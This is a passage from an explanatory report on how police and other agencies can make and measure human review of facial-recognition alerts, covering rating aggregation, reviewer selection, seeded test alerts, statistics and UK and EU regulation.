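Two reviewers can rate each pair on a scale, say from −3 for "certainly different" to +3 for "certainly the same", instead of answering yes or no. Software can then average the ratings, which takes each reviewer's confidence into account. If one reviewer gives −3 and the other +1, the average is −1, so the more confident reviewer's answer, "different", prevails without any argument.

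An algorithm's similarity scores can also be averaged with people's ratings, if software converts them to the same scale. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) examined when this helps, using existing test results from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Each person had judged 84 pairs of faces, with 30 seconds per pair. The researchers averaged the ratings of every possible pair of people, and of each person with an algorithm.

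They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that someone shown one same-person pair and one different-person pair gives the same-person pair the higher rating for likeness. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The benefit of averaging is

benefit = AUC of the averaged ratings − AUC of the better partner

Averaging helped most when the partners were about equally accurate, and helped less as the gap between them grew. When the gap was large enough, the average was less accurate than the better partner alone. For a person and the algorithm, the limit was a gap of about 0.092 in AUC. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could therefore still improve on the algorithm's 0.947, but including most people below that level made the result worse.

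This suggests averaging the person's and the algorithm's answers when the gap is below the limit, and otherwise using the algorithm's answer alone. This rule gave an average AUC of 0.969, better than using the algorithm alone or averaging everyone's answers with it. Under this rule, a person can help without being as good as the algorithm. By contrast, volunteers who saw an algorithm's verdict and made the final decision usually did worse than the algorithm.

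An agency can't simply adopt 0.092 as its limit, because Phillips and colleagues derived it from the same answers on which they tested the rule, and a second test gave a wider limit. To use the rule, an agency would also need to know how accurate each staff member is. The examiners' ratings were real, but the researchers combined them afterwards, so nobody has shown that the method works in daily casework.

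Averaging the operator's rating with the system's is also less promising for live alerts than for a general set of pairs. The system raises an alert only when its own rating is high, so even false alerts have high ratings, and averaging could result in a lookalike being accepted as a match. Averaging makes more sense where reviewers also see pairs that the system has rejected, as when they check travellers whom a passport gate has refused.

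Groups of people can do well without an algorithm. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic laboratories that reached a joint answer on 20 difficult comparisons were more accurate than individual examiners, super-recognisers or algorithms. Individuals and laboratories had up to two months, and the laboratories could use their normal tools and procedures, so the result is realistic for court work. But it doesn't show how much of the laboratories' advantage came from having several people.

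### Asking the same person again

A small force may have only one reviewer available. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, asked 113 American volunteers to judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session. Averaging a volunteer's first two ratings gave better results than a single rating, and averaging all three was better still. Combining ratings from different people helped more than averaging one person's ratings.

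This works because people don't always make the same mistakes. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment in which people judged the same 200 pairs on three consecutive days. They were right about 90% of the time each day, but they judged only 75% to 80% of the pairs correctly on all three days. The fingerprint examiners were also inconsistent. When researchers retested them months later, they did not repeat 70% of their missed matches, while a different examiner would have contradicted 81% of them.

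In a second experiment, Carragher and Hancock spread the three judgments over three weeks and found that the delay added no benefit. An examiner working from a shop's security picture could therefore judge a shuffled list in the morning and again after lunch, but an operator handling a live alert rarely has time for a second look.

### Training and selection

Feature-comparison training teaches people to check the ears, moles, scars and other details one by one. It might have helped the London officer who ran after the wrong man, but Carragher and Hancock report that training courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by around 6% or not at all.

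Few police users have had even that much training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face searches had completed formal training. Agencies should still teach staff that a match is not proof of identity, because staff can learn this rule in an afternoon even though many people never become skilled at comparing faces.

Choosing staff by tested ability could do more. The average gain is roughly

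gain = r × i × spread of ability

where r is the correlation between the test and performance at work, and i depends on how selective the agency is. It is 0.8 if the agency takes the best half of its candidates and 1.27 if it takes the best quarter. The 24 passport officers in White and colleagues' experiment were right on 48.1% of lists, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. If r is 0.5, taking the best half would raise the average to about 54%, and taking the best quarter would raise it to 58%.

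The value of r is a guess. When people take the same face-matching test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.65 to 0.78, and the correlation with performance at work is probably weaker. White and colleagues suggest building tests into the software that staff already use, which should make the test more like the job. They studied working passport officers, but did not select anyone by test and then measure the gain.

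Asking people how good they are at face matching is a poor substitute for testing them. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, volunteers' estimates of their own accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at only 0.34, and a questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict how well they used the algorithm's help. Volunteers who were better at the task without help tended to use the algorithm's help better, so a test of unaided face matching may also identify people who will work well with a system.

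### Time, breaks and rotation

A careful face comparison does not take long, though harder pairs need more time. Hua and colleagues report that people with no time limit usually answer in five or six seconds. In one experiment they cite, accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, and near 90% when they appeared for two seconds or with no limit.

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, wrong verdicts seemed to do the least harm after a ten-second look. A force could have the software disable the "accept" button for the first ten seconds of each alert. At eight alerts per shift, this would add at most 80 seconds of work, but the person on the concourse would walk about 13 metres during each wait. None of these experiments tested such a delay, and an operator could spend the ten seconds looking at something else.

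The main argument for breaks and rotation is that people who watch video for long periods become less vigilant, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A force could have the operator in the van swap with an officer outside every half-hour. But an alert may go unanswered during each swap, and the new operator has to learn which alerts colleagues have already dealt with. Rotation also requires more officers who are good at comparing faces. If only one person in a force does well on the test, moving that person outside for half the shift could reduce accuracy more than tiredness would.

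## What must an agency measure to know whether its human check works?

An agency that introduces a new screen, a second reviewer or scheduled breaks must measure operators' decisions before and after the change to know whether it helped. The system's log can supply much of this information if the software automatically records when each alert arrived, when an operator opened it and what the operator decided. The log in Los Angeles patrol cars did not reliably show what the operator decided.

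### Six measures from the log

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per operator-hour | The number rises but staffing does not | More wanted people are passing the camera |
| Queue length and longest wait | People have gone before anyone checks their alert | One unusually full train |
| Time per decision | Decisions get quicker as the queue grows, or always take a second or two | Obvious mismatches, or repeat alerts that the operator recognises |
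| Share of alerts accepted | Nearly all or nearly none | Nearly all the alerts really are correct, or false |
| Share of accepted alerts later proved right | The share falls | Fewer wanted people are passing the camera |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Reviewers almost never disagree | The faces are easy to compare |

Each warning sign can have a harmless explanation, so an agency has to consider the measures together. If operators are overloaded, they should decide faster and disagree more when the queue is long, then return to normal when it clears. If they trust the system too much, they will accept matches quickly even when the queue is empty. An agency should compare the same operators at busy and quiet times, because some people are naturally faster than others.

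Reviewers can appear to agree more than they really do when nearly all alerts are correct. Two reviewers who each accept 97% of alerts at random, without looking at the faces, will still agree on 94% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If these two reviewers agreed on 95% of alerts, their kappa would be only 0.14. The second reviewer must not know the first one's answers, since copying them all would produce a perfect score.

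An agency should keep a separate count of matches where officers never spoke to the person, because counting these unresolved cases as right or wrong would distort the result.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

The share of alerts that an operator accepts depends on the system as well as the operator:

share accepted = PPV × H + (1 − PPV) × F

PPV is the positive predictive value, H is the share of correct alerts that the operator accepts, and F is the share of false alerts that the operator accepts. Suppose a careful operator accepts 98% of correct alerts and 20% of false ones, while a careless operator accepts 99% and 92%. The table shows the results for 1,000 alerts.

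| System and operator | Correct alerts | Alerts accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Accepted alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful operator | 970 | 957 | 6 | 99.4% |
| Good system, operator who accepts everything | 970 | 1,000 | 30 | 97.0% |
| Poor system, careless operator | 500 | 955 | 460 | 52% |

The careful operator with the good system and the careless one with the poor system both accept about 96% of alerts, but the first lets through six wrong matches and the second 460. A manager can easily tell them apart by finding out how the stops ended.

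An operator who accepts everything from a good system is much harder to spot, because 97% of the accepted matches are still right. Western Australia's 100 deployments produced roughly 300 alerts. In that many alerts, such an operator would accept nine wrong matches and a careful one about two. If several operators shared those alerts, the force would have almost no evidence for judging any one of them.

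### Inserted threats at airports

An agency can measure operators more directly with seeded test alerts, whose answers it already knows. A seeded false match shows two people who look alike, and the operator should reject it. A seeded true match shows two pictures of the same person. The agency needs both kinds, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every seeded false match.

The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use a version called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If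 it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance.

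| Reliability | Suitable use | Tests needed per screener, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect an individual, at a minimum | 214 |
| 0.9 | Decisions that affect an individual, ideally | 481 |

The average screener took 345 tests in six months, which is enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9. The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because the average screener was by then catching over 90% of the images and most scores were close to the maximum. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when average scores approach 90%.

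Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), also advised airports to collect many results before judging a screener. In that study, scores were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, where screeners caught so many of the projected threat images that their scores hardly differed.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong skill, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' inserted-image scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose inserted-image score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study had found a modest link in one set of data and none in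 another, so this result is useful evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real items.

The scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. Screeners did better on inserted images than on covert tests, perhaps because some images were easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at an international airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. The airport's data also did not include false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c.

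Inserted tests can also measure how attention changes during a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA, describes a study that used such tests on airport screeners and found that detection declined after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Could a face-matching desk do the same?

Face-matching desks that handle many alerts could easily mix in tests, as airports do. If 20 people reviewed Facewatch's 1,600 or so daily alerts and 3% of what they saw were tests, each reviewer would take 100 tests in about six weeks.

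A police force with few alerts would have trouble running enough of these tests. The European airport aimed to insert threats into 2.9% of bags, but the same share of Western Australia's 292 alerts would have been only eight tests. Seeding one false match at every deployment would provide 100 tests, but it would also raise the share of false alerts that operators saw from 3% to 28%.

That could change how operators judge real alerts. The formula for the best criterion predicts that an operator with a d′ of 2 who tries to get as many right answers as possible would accept 77% of false matches when they make up 3% of alerts, but only 30% when they make up 28%. The share of true matches rejected would rise from 0.3% to 7%. A force that ran such tests for a month and then stopped would therefore overestimate how well its ordinary check catches false matches. If it continued the tests, they might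 make operators more careful, which is one reason airports use them.

Seeded tests also create practical problems in face matching that they don't create in baggage screening. The software has to identify a test as one as soon as the operator answers, before officers approach anybody. A real alert may arrive while the operator is busy with a test. An operator who looks at the live video can also tell that an alert is a test, because the person in the seeded picture isn't on the concourse.

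A force could avoid that last problem by sending in its own staff, as in the airports' covert tests. It would add to the watchlist a photograph of somebody who closely resembles a staff member, then have the staff member walk past the camera. The force would need to try many pairs beforehand to find one that the system mistakes for a match. This would test the whole chain, including the officers outside, but each test would take far more work than inserting a picture.

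Operators could also misunderstand the announcement. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe when the software reports no inserted threat. Likewise, an operator who accepts a match and learns that it wasn't a test could assume the match is correct, even though the two faces may still belong to different people.

### How much do twenty tests settle?

Suppose an operator rejects 16 of 20 seeded false matches, a success rate of 80%. The operator's true rate could be well above or below that, because the result depends partly on luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a plausible range:

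range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Used repeatedly, the method produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| False matches caught | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

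After 20 tests, the operator might be missing anywhere from 8% to 42% of false matches. A colleague who caught 19 of 20 might be missing 1% to 24%. The two ranges overlap a good deal, so a manager shouldn't conclude that the colleague is better.

The airport results lead to the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues found that a formula called the Spearman–Brown prediction accurately described how reliability grew with the number of tests:

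new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the old reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. In the first half-year, 93 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, so 20 would have given only 0.33. If face tests behaved similarly, about two-thirds of the variation in operators' scores after 20 tests would be chance.

An agency can estimate the catch rate of its whole staff sooner than that of any one operator. If ten operators each take 20 tests and together catch 160 of the 200 false matches, the 95% confidence interval for their overall catch rate is 74% to 85%. The operators should see different pairs of faces, because one unusually close pair of lookalikes could otherwise lower everyone's score.

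### What the law and police guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. It also forbids anyone to act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This stricter rule applies to searches of watchlists and stored photographs, but not to passport gates that only confirm a claimed identity.

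However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control or asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Agencies in these areas act on matches most often. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* points out that the Act also prohibits most police use of live face matching in public places. Article 14 therefore matters more for searches of stored images.

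The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and most other stand-alone uses (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum error rate for reviewers or require anyone to test them. Knowing that a system makes mistakes may not protect reviewers much, since Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some labels were wrong and followed them anyway. The article also doesn't specify whether a second reviewer may know the first reviewer's answer, which can determine whether the second check is worth having.

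British police are not covered by the Act and follow guidance from the College of Policing, which requires forces to record the true recognition rate and the false alert rate. The College describes accuracy as a combination of the technology and the human decision, but both rates count only the system's alerts. Suppose a force tests the system on ten of its own staff, and the system recognises nine but the operator dismisses three of those alerts. The recorded recognition rate is still 90%, although only six people would have been stopped.

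Forces could learn more from these tests by recording the operator's answer as well. They could also make better use of their separate counts of dismissed and "confirmed" false alerts:

share of false alerts that got past the operator = confirmed false alerts ÷ all false alerts

If an operator dismisses 12 alerts and officers find that another three were wrong, the estimated share of wrong alerts that the operator missed is 3 out of 15, or 20%. This may be too low, because some of the dismissed alerts could have been correct. If four were, the true share would be 3 out of 11, or 27%.

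The UK government plans to replace the current mix of laws and guidance on police facial recognition. On 4 November, after a consultation that drew 13,845 responses, the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog could pause deployments, and police would have to show independent evidence that their technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government intends to introduce the framework in its Police Reform Bill, and the watchdog would consult on a code of practice.

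As described, the evidence about discrimination would be about the technology, so a force could provide it without measuring its operators. A code of practice could still require seeded tests. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer little legal accountability when police break them, which is a reason to put the most important duties in the law itself.

According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Robert Williams, his 2024 settlement with Detroit bars police from arresting someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. Police must have independent evidence before they hold a line-up, and they must train officers in the technology's risks. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. Such an audit can find wrong matches that police accepted, but it can't find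 correct matches that an examiner rejected, because those never led to a warrant.

### Standards, audits and published figures

The ISO/IEC 19795 series of international standards for testing biometric systems covers the accuracy of algorithms, and parts of it consider the staff who attend the equipment, but Edakoth and colleagues point out that it does not address human review of the results. Guidelines from FISWG, a working group of forensic face-comparison specialists, define the reviewer's role and procedures but not how to measure the performance of algorithm and reviewer together. Two products can therefore score the same in a standard test even if reviewers find one product's mistakes much harder to catch.

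The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited several police forces that use face matching. According to the ICO (2025), the first audit examined how South Wales Police and Gwent Police govern the technology, train staff, retain personal information and assess risks. The ICO (2025) reports a high level of assurance that the two forces' procedures comply with data protection law. It also says its audits do not assess the technology in detail.

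Later audits covered other forces, including Leicestershire, which at the time searched only stored images, and Essex, which agreed to take part. Essex had already paused its live deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

The ICO audited Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire police by reviewing policies, interviewing staff, inspecting records and watching demonstrations, Biometric Update reports. It rated both forces "reasonable" for live face matching but gave Greater Manchester only a "limited" rating for stored-image searches, because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff roles.

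These methods can establish that a trained person is supposed to check each match. To find out how many wrong matches that person accepts, an auditor would need to know which matches are wrong. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations across five audited forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The areas for improvement included training and checks that the systems are accurate.

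Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO also wants every force to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, whether they come from the technology's design, its training data or the watchlist. Operators' decisions can discriminate too, but testing for this takes many seeded matches, because 20 seeded matches divided among four groups leave only five for each.

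Police forces mostly publish counts of scans, alerts, known errors and arrests. London's Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts in more than 2.5 million scans during part of 2025, and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live face matching. An arrest count doesn't measure how well the human check works, because it depends heavily on who is on the watchlist.

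The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li make a broader criticism, described in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. They argue that the early London and South Wales trials could not count the wanted people the system missed, and that police should test whether the software works within an organisation and with its staff. The Metropolitan Police replied that its early testing was limited, so it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory measured missed matches using volunteers, which answers part of the criticism, but its test doesn't show what operators do with alerts.

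No police force appears to publish how long alerts wait, how long operators spend on each one or how many known false matches they catch. The New Zealand supermarket trial came closer than most, and its figures show that staff confirmed 69% of alerts. But that acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the rest were the system's mistakes and how many were correct matches that staff rejected.
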